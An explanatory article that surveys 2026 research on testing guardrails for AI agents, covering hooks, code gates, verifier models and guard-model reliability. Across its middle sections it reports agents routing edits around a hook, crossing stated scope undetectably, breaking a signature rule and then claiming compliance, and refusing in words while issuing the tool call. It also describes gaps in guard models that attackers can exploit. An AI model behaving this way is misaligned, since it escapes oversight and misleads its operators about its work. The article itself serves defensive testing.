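Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, measured how often tests detect changes of this kind. Mutation testing puts small deliberate faults into a program and counts how many a test suite detects. They made 1,084 altered versions of ten workflows built with OpenAI's Agents SDK. In an airline customer service workflow, for example, the agent that answers general questions must not call the tool that changes seats, and an altered version might permit that call. To allow for the model's randomness, they ran each test three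 times and counted a fault as detected if at least two runs differed from the original workflow's usual behavior.

They compared a full suite with three smaller ones that imitate common ways of testing:

| Test suite | Detected when a forbidden call became possible (177 versions) | Detected when someone deleted a restriction (100 versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke test of the agents nearest the start | 56% | 28% |
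| Random tenth of all tests | 40% | 19% |
| One or two tasks per agent | 50% | 20% |
| Full suite, including a probe for every forbidden call | 100% | 100% |

The full suite scores 100% because the researchers counted only faults that at least one of its tests could reveal, so the useful result is how much the others miss. In each of the middle column's 177 cases, an agent made a call that the original workflow forbade, and the smoke test missed 78 of them. The results in the right-hand column look worse, but they matter less because deleting a restriction did no harm by itself. In the researchers' setup, the agent still couldn't call the tool unless it was also permitted.

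The smaller suites are simple stand-ins, and the restrictions ran in the researchers' own test program, so these percentages don't describe any company's real tests. But the cause of the gap is probably common. Tests usually ask an agent to do its job, which seldom leads it to try a forbidden tool, so they pass with or without the restriction. The remedy is a test that attempts the forbidden call. A scripted model makes this test more reliable, since a real model may not make the call, which would leave the restriction untested.

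Waghmare and Sufi switched off five of OPCP's protections one at a time, including the one that enforces a denial, and ran 43 test cases against each altered version. The tests detected all five changes. The researchers chose the five themselves and don't claim to have covered every possible fault.

They also found a gap in another part of OPCP, which accepts a change of supplier if every regression test gives the expected result. It accepts the change even when there are no tests, because "every test passed" is trivially true. The same can happen to a guardrail whose tests are in its own folder. If a developer deletes the folder, both the guardrail and its tests are gone, and the remaining suite passes.

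A check can also be missing even though nobody removed it. In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (October 2026), developer Markus Eisele describes a hook he wrote to keep a coding agent away from an application's configuration. He attached it to the `write_file` tool. The agent changed the source code as he asked, and the new code passed its test. When he read the tool calls, he found that the agent had used a different tool, `apply_diff`, and that neither edit had gone through the hook. The edits were harmless, so nothing else would have alerted him.

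Eisele then extended the hook to four editing tools, and it blocked an edit that his policy allowed. The hook had looked for the tool's arguments in a field called `input` and refused the call when it didn't find them. He noticed this fault on his next attempt, but had found the earlier one only by reading the tool calls. Saltzer and Schroeder predicted that mistakes that refuse access would be easier to notice than mistakes that grant it. Eisele acknowledges that his hook still didn't cover shell commands.

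A hook in Claude Code can also fail to run because of the pattern that selects which tools it applies to. Anthropic notes that the pattern `mcp__memory` matches no tool, because Claude Code treats it as a complete tool name. A developer has to write `mcp__memory__.*` to cover every tool on the memory server. A test that runs the hook's script directly would pass with either pattern, so only a test that sends a forbidden call through the harness would reveal that the hook never runs.

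### Changing the refund after approval

To test binding, the tester pauses the harness between verdict and execution and changes an argument. For example, the guardrail approves a refund of 80 dollars for order 1004, and the tester's code then changes the amount to 800 in the copy that the payment tool will use. The harness should stop the refund or ask for a new verdict. If the payment service receives a request for 800 dollars, the harness has applied the verdict to a refund that the guardrail did not approve.

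Testers should make the change where real code could make it, such as in a saved session, a retry queue or another plugin. Claude Code runs all hooks that match a tool call in parallel, and a hook can rewrite the call's arguments. If the shop had one hook that checks the amount and another that converts currencies, a tester should find out whether the first hook receives the original or the converted amount.

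A second version keeps the arguments the same and changes the shop's records. After the guardrail approves a refund for order 1001, the tester marks the order as already refunded and lets the harness continue. A system that compares only arguments will pay again, whereas one that ties its verdicts to the state of the order should refuse.

In some systems, the checker and the shell interpret the same text differently. *ParseGap* (2026) tested eight coding agents and found that the shell could run something different from what the checker had approved.

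### Repeating the tests in every mode

A pass applies only to the configuration tested. If the shop has three agents, streams some replies, retries failed calls and resumes saved sessions, there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. Running the five tests in each combination takes 120 runs, or about an hour at 30 seconds per run. This is feasible because no run needs a language model.

Whether a hook runs can depend on the mode. According to Anthropic, hooks from Claude Code's settings files also run when a sub-agent calls a tool, so a refund check configured there should run for both the main agent and its sub-agents. But Claude Code skips a session-start hook that calls an MCP tool at launch and when a user resumes an earlier session, because the MCP servers aren't available yet. The same hook does run when a session restarts after the user clears the conversation, so a tester who tried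 only that case would miss the failure.

Claude Code can start shell commands through its Monitor tool as well as its usual shell tool, Bash. A hook for Bash covers Monitor's shell commands only from version 2.1.314 onward. The shop therefore needs to rerun its tests after each upgrade, and on every machine that might still have an older version.

Retries can cause the double refund described earlier, because the harness can't distinguish a lost reply from the payment service from a refund that never happened. Waghmare and Sufi simulated three such situations, each with 50 variants. A policy of retrying every failure with the next available supplier duplicated the effect in all 150. OPCP stopped and recorded the outcome as uncertain, so no second supplier acted. The same caution kept OPCP from completing any of the 50 requests in which the timeout came before the supplier had done anything.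 The retry policy completed all 50 without duplicates.

The researchers also killed OPCP's process at three points and restarted it. All 60 runs eventually reported success, but 25 had produced the effect twice. In 20 of these, OPCP had kept its record of earlier requests only in memory, so it lost the record in the crash and sent the request to a different supplier. In the other five, OPCP had saved the record to disk and went back to the original supplier, but that supplier didn't recognize the repeated request. Preventing duplicates in every case required both a saved record and a supplier that recognizes repeats.

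The shop's tester can look for duplicate refunds by dropping the payment service's reply, killing the harness and restarting it. The payment service should then show one refund. The request needs the same identifying key each time, because if the model proposes the same refund under a new key, OPCP treats it as a new request.

### What 48 blocked attacks out of 48 can show

One run of a forced test can be conclusive because the harness executes the same code each time. Tests of whether a guardrail returns the right verdicts are less conclusive, because requests vary endlessly and a tester can try only some of them. Vendors often report that a guardrail made no mistakes in a certain number of cases, which is stronger evidence the more cases they tested.

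*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, March 2026) describes a system that intercepts tool calls in 14 agent frameworks and suspends each one until it reaches a verdict, adding a median of 8.3 milliseconds. The system extracts all the text from a call's arguments, searches it for 22 patterns that suggest an attack, and then applies the company's policies. It blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' test set.

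Let *p* be the true share of attacks that a guardrail misses. If the tester draws *n* attacks independently and at random, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For *n* = 48, the result is about 6%. A guardrail that misses one attack in 17 would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 48. The approximation 3/*n* works well once *n* is above about 30.

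| Attacks tried, none missed | Miss rate the result can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 48 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first two rows also apply to AEGIS. Its 48 attacks included 11 that tried to manipulate a database and 2 that tried to send data out, so a company worried mainly about stolen data has only two relevant cases.

The 6% is also too favorable to AEGIS, because the 48 attacks were not a random sample. Yuan and colleagues derived them from documented techniques, and AEGIS's patterns are also designed to detect known techniques. They acknowledge that AEGIS may miss new variants. No formula can correct for this, since real attackers don't choose at random either, and one who finds a request that gets through can send it repeatedly.

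The false-alarm rate is better supported. AEGIS blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls from workflows that resembled production use, a rate of 1.2%. If those calls were a random sample, the true rate would probably be between 0.4% and 2.6%. But all six were database queries that contained an "or" condition, so the rate would be far higher for an agent that writes many such queries and might be zero for one that never uses a database.

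None of these figures measures coverage. AEGIS modifies the software libraries that an agent uses to contact its model, and Yuan and colleagues exclude tool calls made outside those libraries.

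## Experiments on models instructed to check before they act

A tester can delay or break a check only if code calls it. Many agents instead rely on a sentence in the prompt, such as the shop's instruction to call check_refund_policy before issue_refund. Whether every action is checked, and whether the check comes first, then depends on the model's output, which a tester can only sample.

A model that rarely skips a check can still be likely to skip at least one over a long task. Suppose it checks before 98% of its writes, meaning the calls that change a record. If lapses are independent, the chance that it completes *n* writes with every check done is 0.98ⁿ, which is about 82% for 10 writes, 36% for 50 and 13% for 100. To have a 95% chance of completing 50 writes with every check done, the model would need to check before 99.9% of its writes.

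Lapses probably aren't independent. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes agents that refuse when no permitted option exists, but under urgency start to call the same hard rule a negotiable guideline. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, reports that prohibitions weaken in long conversations while instructions to do something last. If lapses cluster, more runs have every check done, but the bad runs are worse. In the extreme case, 49 runs out of 50 are perfect and the other makes 50 unchecked writes, which still averages one missed check per 50 writes. The bad run may well be the one where the customer puts the most pressure on the agent.

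### Rules that exist only as text

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examined 5,017 constraints that agentic systems place on their calls to language models. Code enforces 78% of them. But 67% of the constraints that belong to the prompt are only requests to the model, including 268 that code could check.

Coding agents similarly separate instructions the model reads from controls the program enforces. Developers who use Claude Code can put standing instructions in CLAUDE.md and can also set permission rules and sandbox restrictions, which the program enforces. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how many security rules in CLAUDE.md files have a matching built-in control.

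Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files in August 2026 and extracted 4,661 lines or sentences containing words such as "must" or "never". A language model judged whether breaking each rule could cause a security or privacy harm, and whether Claude Code documents a control that covers the whole rule without added code. To match, the control had to cover the same action and target, under the same conditions and with the same person's approval. The model classified 870 as security rules and matched 144 of them (16.6%) to a control.

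Two security practitioners then labeled 180 of the extracts without seeing the model's answers or each other's. They agreed about the match for 111 of the 115 extracts that both considered security rules. After they settled their disagreements and Yan weighted the sample, the estimate fell to 4.4%, with a 95% interval of 2.6% to 6.7%. The model had found every match the practitioners accepted, but they accepted only 35% of its matches. It tended to count a rule as matched if a control could block the command, even when the control couldn't express the rule's condition. For example, the command npm publish releases a software package. A permission rule can block the command entirely, but it can't enforce "run npm publish only when cutting a release", because it can't detect when a release is under way.

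Developers could still enforce some of the other 95%. Yan excluded hooks because they require code or a model's judgment, but a hook that runs a secret scanner could enforce much of "never commit secrets". Some teams may already have such a hook, while others may never have switched on the control that matches their rule. The extraction also missed about a third of the security rules in 50 files that a practitioner read in full, and on a second collection of files the language model found matches for 25.1%. The share depends on the sample and on how strictly one defines a match, but it was a minority every time. The wording of a rule didn't reliably show whether it had a control, so a developer can't tell from the file whether anything enforces a rule, even one with "never" in capitals.

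### Moving the policy from the prompt into code

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) measured what changes when code enforces part of a policy that was previously only in the prompt. They used the airline tasks from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark also used to test LEANGUARD and NOMOS. The agent's prompt contains the airline's policy, but the tools accept any well-formed call. For example, the cancellation tool confirms that a reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the fare rules forbid cancellation.

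When the agent used gpt-4o-mini, 78% of its failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool returning an error. The agent could report success, and an operator reading the transcript would find no sign of a problem.

The researchers then placed four gates between the model and the tools. Each gate is a short function that reads the proposed call and the current database. If a gate rejects the call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. The first gate blocks cancellations that the policy forbids, the second checks baggage changes, and the third prevents changes to the number of passengers. The fourth enforces the instruction to "look before you change anything" by blocking writes to any record the agent hasn't read in that session.

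| Agent's model | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gpt-4o-mini result is unlikely to be luck, since it was replicated. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it solved in all five attempts from 8% to 26%. The evidence for the gpt-5.2 result is weaker, because nobody replicated it and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

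Reddy and colleagues looked for signs that the gates themselves caused the gain. gpt-4o-mini's success rose by 19.2 points on the 26 tasks where a gate rejected something, and by 5 points on the other 24, which could be chance. They also ran two negative controls, settings in which the gates should make no difference if they work by stopping forbidden writes. The first was τ²-bench's shop, where the tools already block many forbidden calls. Success fell from 40 of 64 runs to 37 with the gates, a difference that could be chance and that the researchers mostly attribute to a bug in their gates. The second was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, another test of tool use, where bad calls generally return errors. The gate never rejected anything in 200 entries, and success was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it.

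These controls support the explanation that gates help when a tool would otherwise carry out the forbidden change. They also suggest that putting the rule inside the tools is a simpler remedy for anyone who can edit them.

The gates were uneven. The researchers audited the four gates and a fifth candidate, and counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided that write:

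| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy (fifth candidate) | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the 12-point improvement. It was the only gate whose removal lowered success, but success fell by only 2 points. The total gain is better established than each gate's share of it. Success rose when the passenger gate was removed, even though that gate was right every time, probably because blocking a forbidden write doesn't ensure that the agent finds a permitted one. In one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

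A mistake in a gate's code could also remove its protection, because the gates let actions through when they hit an error. The researchers wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same tasks, so the gains might be smaller on new ones. They also didn't test whether a more forceful prompt would produce some of the same improvement. A prompt would be unlikely to help in one task, where the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. The agents handled that task correctly in 16 of 16 runs with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them. The gate reads the booking from the database, so the customer's story doesn't affect it.

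Newer models have replaced both gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5.2, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to current agents. A gate rejected at least one call in 43 of the 250 gpt-5.2 runs. Reddy and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the stronger model still attempts forbidden writes, although the gates may have rejected some of those calls by mistake.

More recent models also cross boundaries they were told to respect. *ScopeBench* (2026) gives agents a goal and a stated scope, which may rule out certain hosts or accounts. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 stayed within scope in 126 of 180 runs. It crossed a boundary in the other 54, but only 17 of those runs could be detected from the submitted answer. In the remaining 37, the answer included nothing the agent had gained by going out of scope.

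### The right result without the required steps

An agent can skip a check and still get the right result. If the shop's agent refunds a broken mug without looking up the order, and the order happens to qualify, the payment service's records will be correct. A benchmark that examines only the final database counts this run as a success, even though the agent would have made the same refund if the order hadn't qualified.

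*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found that 48 of 58 τ²-bench runs (83%) in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score broke at least one procedural rule. The model is old, and the most common violation, combining text for the customer with a tool call in one message, is fairly harmless. The agent also did sums itself when the policy required a calculator tool. The result therefore shows that an agent can break rules and still get a perfect score, but the 83% isn't a rate of missing safety checks.

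Measuring an agent's steps requires a record of the whole run. *AgentLTL* (2026) scores whether tool calls happened in the required sequence separately from whether the answer was correct. The right sequence alone isn't enough, because looking up order 1001 doesn't prepare an agent to refund order 1002. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) therefore counts an earlier lookup only if it concerns the record the agent then acts on.

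Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, tried to enforce such steps with a second language model. Whenever the agent proposes a call that would change data, code holds the call and sends it to this verifier with the policy, a checklist for that tool and the full conversation. The verifier checks the call against the checklist and either passes it or blocks it and sends the agent a list of what is missing, such as an offer of insurance to the customer. Calls that only read data run without this check.

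The baseline was the same agent with the policy in its prompt and no verifier. The researchers ran each of the 50 airline tasks four times and counted a task as solved only if all four runs succeeded. PolicyGuard raised the share of tasks solved from 46% to 58% for GPT 5.4, from 72% to 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the gain came from the 24 tasks in which the agent should refuse the request. On the 26 tasks that required a permitted change, GPT 5.4 and Gemini did no better with PolicyGuard than without it.

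In a further experiment, GPT 5.4 reviewed each of its own proposed writes with the same policy and checklist. This raised the share from 46% to only 50%. Asking the agent's model to look again was less effective than sending the call to a separate verifier, even though the verifier used the same model.

PolicyGuard also reduced the share of executed writes for which the agent had skipped a required lookup. The share fell from 14.7% to 4.2% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 33.8% to 29.1% for GPT 5.4. A write made without the lookup might still have been correct.

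One reason is that a check run just before a write comes late in the procedure. In τ²-bench's phone company, the agent is supposed to diagnose a fault, tell the customer how to fix it and then verify the result. Much of this happens in conversation, with no write to check. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, prove that even a perfect verifier can guarantee that the agent follows the procedure only if it runs before every action that could be the first to break the procedure. Once an agent has given the wrong instruction, blocking a later write can't make the sequence correct.

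PolicyGuide turns the written policy into a graph of steps. Each time the customer sends a message, a verifier model finds the first step the agent hasn't completed and tells the agent to do it. Code stores the agent's position in the graph between messages. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT 5.4 completed in all four runs:

| Domain | Policy in the prompt | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
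| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Shop | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Phone company | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

PolicyGuide made the largest difference at the phone company, where just over half of the policy's requirements concern the order of steps. The small differences at the shop could be due to chance.

The researchers also examined the steps in 160 runs at the phone company. Two of them independently listed the required steps from the written policy and then agreed on a final version. Their percentages imply these counts:

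| Agent | Right final result | Right result and every required step |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 79 | 28 (17.5%) |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 (13.1%) |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 (56.2%) |

PolicyGuard produced nine more correct results than the plain agent, but seven fewer runs in which both the result and the procedure were correct. A company that checked only final results would have recorded an improvement. Even with PolicyGuide, the agent skipped or misordered a step in 52 of the 142 runs that reached the correct result.

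In the comparison most directly relevant to instructions, Kang and colleagues removed the verifier and put the complete graph in the agent's own prompt. The share of airline tasks solved in all four runs rose from 46% to 48%, compared with 62% with the external verifier. On a smaller set of 40 tasks at each of the other two companies, the share rose from 25% to 32.5% at the phone company, compared with 67.5% with the verifier, and fell from 57.5% to 35% at the shop, compared with 72.5%. The agent had exact instructions in both arrangements, but it followed them much more reliably when another program tracked its progress.

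PolicyGuide can still let a write run without passing a check. It intercepts the first unauthorized write after each customer message, then stops intercepting them until the next message. If the agent immediately repeats the call, it can go through, so in the shop a forbidden refund could succeed on the second attempt.

### When the model has the rule and acts against it

Some violations happen because the model overlooks a rule or the rule drops out of its context. In others, the model outputs the rule shortly before taking the action that breaks it.

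*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, had to pay a research grant. The payment needed two signatures and had only one. The documentation included an exception procedure for re-sending payments that a bank had returned. The agent first tried to sign under an authorized person's name, which the tool rejected, then stopped and reported that a signature was missing. After a second prompt to continue, it wrote that the exception was for returned payments and used it anyway. Its final report claimed that it had followed the documentation. When the user stated the rule directly, the same model did not break it, even after six prompts to continue. This is one task with one small model, so it can't show how common the behavior is, but it shows that a rule's appearance in a transcript is poor evidence that the agent obeyed it.

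A refusal in the transcript isn't much better evidence. *Lumen-bench* (2026) has a separate category, the "say-do gap", for cases such as a model declining a request in words while also issuing the tool call. The harness executes the call regardless of the accompanying text.

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) separates retrieving a policy from following it. Its agents were told to fetch the company's response policy with a tool, and they did so in all 30 trials under each of three setups. One required step, a service credit, appears in the records of only 20, 14 and 20 of those trials, respectively. Counting calls to the policy tool would have shown 100% coverage, but dependence failed because nothing in these trials made later actions wait for the steps in the policy.

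The rule may also disappear during a long task, because harnesses often replace old conversation with a summary to save space. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found cases in which the summary kept the goal but dropped a prohibition, and the agent then took the prohibited action. In one case, an agent reported that it was holding back a software release and published it on the next turn. In another task, given the same faulty summary, one model asked for approval before suspending five accounts, while another suspended them without asking. Summarizing the conversation would not affect a rule stored in a gate.

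Two experiments changed only what happens after the system recognizes a problem. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) compared runs that could continue after a safety flag with runs that the program aborted when a flag appeared. Aborting reduced the attack success rate from 48.3% to 10.8% overall, and to between 0% and 2% for five closed models. The remaining successes came from open-weight models whose flags never triggered a stop. In a larger set of tasks, attacks on Grok-4.3 still succeeded 31.7% of the time because the program couldn't parse the flags.

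*ResidualAuth* (2026) expresses the same difference in two short equations. Let *A* be 1 if the agent proposes an action and *y* be 1 if the action is authorized. The executed action *E* is then:

advisory check: *E* = *A*
hard gate: *E* = *A* × *y*

An agent using a Qwen model attempted eight unauthorized actions in 128 runs with the advisory system, which carried them all out, and eight in a separate 128 runs with the hard gate, which blocked them all. The gate blocks unauthorized actions by definition, provided it knows which actions are authorized, so the empirical finding is that the model still attempted them.

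### What a gate in code can't decide

The case for leaving some rules to a model is stronger than these results might suggest. Kang and colleagues found that 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline's policy depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. A booking made after the customer says "yes, go ahead" and one made without consent can produce identical tool calls, so a gate that receives only the call has to return the same verdict for both.

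They also calculated the cost of leaving out the history. Let *Y* be 1 if a call complies with the policy, and let *p* be the probability of this given both the call *A* and its history. If a guard sees only the call and gives it a compliance score *g*(*A*), its smallest possible expected squared error is:

E[(*Y* − *g*(*A*))²] = E[*p*(1 − *p*)] + E[Var(*p* | *A*)]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, and the second is the error added by hiding that history. If half of the shop's identical refund calls follow a customer's consent and half don't, and consent alone determines whether a refund is allowed, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25. More computation on the call alone can't reduce the second term.

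The agent completed none of its 104 runs on tasks that required a change when a version of PolicyGuard checked its actions without the conversation, compared with 26% when the verifier had the conversation. ToolGuard, a system of coded guards that check arguments without the conversation, reduced Sonnet 4.6's score on the airline tasks from 72% to 58% by blocking legitimate changes. The agent often retried with different arguments, and the share of writes with a skipped lookup rose from 14.7% to 35.5%. A rigid gate can therefore make an agent follow procedure less closely even while it blocks some forbidden calls.

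*LEANGUARD* had a similar drawback in its tests against attackers' instructions. Besides the shell commands, it refused 1,143 trades in finance and 1,082 changes to telecom records because it couldn't determine their effects. Some of the rules it lacked, such as one against transferring a customer to a human too early, would be hard to write as code. But it also lacked a limit on how much extra data a customer can buy in total, which code could probably enforce by adding up earlier purchases.

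Code can sometimes enforce a rule that depends on the conversation. If the shop makes customers confirm refunds by pressing a button, their consent is recorded in a database, where a gate can check it. This works for a yes or no to a particular refund, but not for deciding whether an angry message amounts to a complaint that a manager should see.

Better models help. In the airline tests, the smaller GPT 5.4-mini solved 20% of tasks in all four runs, GPT 5.4 solved 46%, and Sonnet 4.6 solved 72%. But a stronger model still needs the relevant facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested models on 60 risky cases in which they couldn't see the information that made an action forbidden, and each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of them. Telling such a model to check first would do little unless it also had a tool to retrieve the missing information.

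This is a reason to split the shop's policy between code and a model. Code can check the amount and the manager's approval. A model may have to judge whether the customer understood the terms, but the harness can still require that judgment before the refund runs, as PolicyGuard does for writes.

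## Experiments on guardrails that are themselves models

Suppose the shop's harness sends every proposed refund to a language model and waits for a verdict. Coverage, ordering, binding and dependence can all hold, and the shop could truthfully say that a model evaluates each request, even if the verdict doesn't depend on the refund amount. Reading the harness's code won't show whether it does.

### Testing with pairs of requests

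A tester can find out by repeating the earlier sensitivity test on many pairs of requests that differ in one field, and counting how often the verdict correctly changes or stays the same. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) builds pairs of this kind to test agents. One pair involves a question about a table with gross and net revenue. When the word "net" is removed from the question, the agent should ask which figure the user wants.

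Here are invented results for 100 pairs. The first request in every pair is permitted, and the guardrail allows it.

| What differs | Pairs | The verdict should | Verdict changed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, 90 or 900 dollars without approval | 10 | Change | 1 | 11 of 20 |
| Recipient, internal or external | 10 | Change | 2 | 12 of 20 |
| Tone, polite or furious | 40 | Stay | 2 | 78 of 80 |
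| Customer's name | 40 | Stay | 0 | 80 of 80 |
| All | 100 | | 5 | 181 of 200 |

The guardrail's accuracy is 90.5%, only slightly above the 90% it would score by allowing everything. Its verdict changed in only 3 of the 20 pairs where it should have (15%) and stayed the same in 78 of the 80 where it should not have changed (97.5%). The shop needs both rates because a guardrail that always returns the same verdict has a perfect second rate, and one that flips a coin changes its verdict in about half of all pairs.

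Published benchmarks can have the same weakness. For *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) built a lookup table that records only each tool's name and whether most calls to it were unsafe. On steps from AgentDojo, the table reached an F1 score of 0.901. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unsafe calls caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The table ignores arguments, so it couldn't distinguish a 90-dollar refund from a 900-dollar one. Its score fell to 0.495 on a type of work that wasn't used to build it. On steps from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, blocking every call reached an F1 of 0.836.

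Guardrail models can do better than a lookup table. In 16 groups of AgentHarm steps, the same tool call with the same arguments appeared in both safe and unsafe contexts. TS-Guard, a small model trained to judge tool calls, gave an average risk score of 0.92 in the unsafe contexts and 0.41 in the safe ones.

A model can also give different verdicts on the same input. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore ran each version of a request three times, mixed the calls for different versions together, and included a placebo that changed only the spacing. An edit matters if it changes the verdicts more than the placebo does. A dry-run mode like Google's would let a company collect such verdicts without blocking any customers.

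### Missing evidence

If the shop bundles the order lookup and the payment into one tool, process_return(1001), a guardrail that receives this call has no payment amount to judge.

In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) tested how hiding evidence affects models' judgments. Seven models judged each of 2,203 recorded cases from four benchmarks, first from the full record and then with some steps hidden. The hidden steps were inside a bundled tool, behind another agent's report, or in earlier history replaced by a marker. Of the judgments that were correct with the full record, 31.0% became wrong or disappeared with bundled tools, 30.9% with another agent's report, and 20.3% with shortened history.

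The type of failure depended on how the researchers told the models to judge. These are the results for bundled tools:

| Method | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge directly | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| List the evidence and assess whether it is sufficient | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Do the same, then audit the result | 9.4% | 39.9% |

The more careful methods gave fewer wrong verdicts but often gave no verdict at all. If a guardrail's harness fails closed, that caution blocks many legitimate actions. If it fails open, the harness lets actions through in exactly the cases where the model reported too little evidence. The comparison between methods is approximate because each row starts from a different set of correct judgments.

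Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost judgments. In a smaller experiment with two models, restoring only the names and order of the steps recovered 34% to 54%, while restoring their arguments and results as well recovered 74% to 83%. Asking again with nothing restored recovered 23% to 33%, so some of the 31% is probably due to variation between runs rather than missing evidence. The models judged recorded cases, so the percentages may not apply to a guardrail that judges one pending action.

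Joos and Pradel (2026) encountered the problem in *AgentBouncer*, a guardrail that intercepts a coding agent's system calls before the kernel carries them out. A language model, the arbiter, judges the calls that no rule or earlier verdict covers. When an attack wrote malicious code into a file that the shell runs at startup, the arbiter received the file's name but not the new content, and 5 of 20 such attacks succeeded. Network requests went through a proxy that gave the arbiter the full address and content of web requests, and the arbiter judged the connection safe in 2 of 100 network attacks. AgentSentinel, a monitor whose model receives neither, judged it safe in 32.

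Truncation can also lose evidence, because a guard model can read only a limited amount of text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out that cutting off either the start or the end of a long input leaves a gap that attackers can use. It instead splits the input into overlapping windows, judges each one separately, and flags the whole input if any window is unsafe. A 10,000-token input then takes about four passes instead of one. The paper describes this as an asynchronous pass, so the verdict may come too late to stop an action. The windows could also miss a violation that depends on two facts far apart in the text, such as a limit near the start of a conversation and a refund near the end.

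Guardrails can also miss unsafe content when all the text fits into the model. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 guardrails and found that they caught a steadily smaller share of unsafe content as the surrounding text grew, while their performance on safe content barely changed.

### The same action in different words

Coding agents often act through a general tool that runs shell commands, so a guardrail may receive a refund as a line of shell text instead of a structured call. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *ToolRosetta*, tested whether this matters. A program rewrote benchmark tool calls as shell commands and checked that each command could be converted back into exactly the same call. The table shows how often guard models blocked harmless steps from AgentDojo:

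| Guard model | Harmless steps blocked, original form | Change in shell form |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 points |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 points |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 points |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 points |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 points |

The first five are specialized guard models, and the last two are general-purpose models with a safety prompt. Safiron, AgentDoG and ShieldAgent were built to judge plans or whole runs, so they were at a disadvantage. TS-Guard's result is more worrying because it judged the original calls well but then blocked 196 harmless steps that it had previously allowed. StepGuard may have been helped by its training data, which included different actions in the same context, much like a paired test, but the researchers say that five guards are too few to identify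 the cause.

These were mostly false alarms, and all seven models caught at least as many of the unsafe AgentDojo steps in shell form as in call form. A 40-line program that converts each command back into a call removes the effect completely. This works only because the researchers had generated the commands from calls, whereas a script that an agent writes itself has no original call to restore.

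The labels around an action can also affect a guardrail's verdict. In their study of shortcuts, Demirkiran and Ernstberger replaced tool names with meaningless ones and kept the descriptions and arguments. The share of steps that Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked rose by 11.5 percentage points. It fell by 8.3 points when they changed the tag around text from outside sources, but the new tag also explicitly marked the text as untrusted, so a change in verdict isn't clearly a mistake. Haiku still blocked every unsafe step. The same two edits changed the share that GPT-5.6 Luna blocked by only 1.0 and 0.0 points.

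The wording of the policy can have a similar effect. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) moved a policy's exceptions from individual clauses to a section at the front without changing their content. This flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, not counting those that would have flipped anyway.

### Asking twice

A model's repeated verdicts can differ even when its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is set to zero, though engineers often expect this setting to produce identical answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the rate of differing verdicts fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper suggests that the remaining variation comes from how providers run the models, such as processing requests in batches. Both models are old and were not acting as guardrails. Among newer safety judges,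 *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* measured rates at temperature zero of 0.7% for a Claude Haiku model and 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini.

A judge's consistency also depends on the material it judges. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku judged sets of five identical responses and gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 sets from a Llama model and 9 of 154 sets from a Qwen model. The judge ran at its default temperature, which probably added some variation.

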